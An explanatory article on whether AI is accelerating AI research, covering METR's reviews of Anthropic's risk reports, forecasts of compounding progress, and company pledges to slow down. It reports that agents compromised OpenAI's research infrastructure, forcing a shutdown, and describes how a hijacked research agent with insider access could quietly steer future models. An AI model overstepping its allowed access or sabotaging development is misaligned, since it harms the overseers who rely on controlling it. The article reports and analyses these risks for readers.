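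People still limit the pace of AI research, because they don't get faster when the model does. By Amdahl's law, if a tenth of the work needs a person and AI makes the rest instant, research can go at most ten times as fast. Anthropic replies that people would then spend nearly all their time on that tenth, steering far more projects than before. It also argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude is good at, while breakthroughs like the Transformer arrive years apart. Its researchers see Claude's gains on the next-step test as an early sign that judgment may improve as other skills have. Anthropic concedes that judgment may not come from more compute and data, and that its curves could flatten, though it has seen no sign of this so far.

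Some forecasts extend the recent trend. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This forecast depends mostly on whether the acceleration does compound. METR has found one large rise in the pace, but a tool that sped up research only once would produce the same rise. METR also cites evidence that some growth rates have increased again recently, which would support compounding, but Anthropic's redactions make it impossible to judge how strong that evidence is.

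Rong He's analysis of the Darwin Gödel Machine found that the agents' edits didn't get better as the agents improved, so a system can improve its own code without its gains compounding. A company could run its own version of the swap test with each new model by giving one research group the new model and another last year's, with the same projects and chips. The reports by Anthropic and OpenAI don't include such a test.

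### Who could slow it down

At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to expand, pause or release a system. On 20 July 2026, for example, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down part of its training system and, for two weeks, paused reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release. It then restored the system with tighter restrictions.

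New restrictions on Astra in August show how hard it is to slow research by restricting one model. In the following week, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but researchers moved most of the freed chips to other work. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, which OpenAI reports offset about 85% of the reduction. These figures imply that Astra-class work had used about a quarter of the combined computing power, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

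Anthropic uses Claude to review every proposed change to its code for bugs and security flaws. In a test on past changes, Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused earlier incidents on the company's website. This reduces the work of human reviewers, but Claude may miss the same problems when reviewing code as it did when writing it.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own set of safety rules, includes a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thought METR's findings showed that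 it already had. Because the policy counts expected progress, Anthropic could reach the threshold before it observes the full acceleration. That can give an earlier warning, but outsiders can't check a company's private forecast.

METR's reviews have found weaknesses in Anthropic's earlier reports on this risk. In May, METR (2026) judged that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey with badly framed questions. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also said the public version of the report understated the acceleration. McCandlish has promised another report with Anthropic's own analysis, and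 the company has agreed to let outside evaluators work inside it.

Both companies say they would slow down under some conditions. OpenAI promises to slow or stop work on systems that it can't make safe enough, and wants a law requiring AI companies to report their progress towards recursive self-improvement. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the pace of improvement. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the idea, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it.

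Anthropic expects it would slow or pause development if other leading developers did the same and everyone could verify it. Verification would be hard because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. A company that kept going in secret could also take the lead.

Sarma and colleagues point to a more immediate danger. An agent that does research inside an AI company has an insider's access to the company's code, data and models, so someone who took control of the agent could quietly influence how the company builds its next models.
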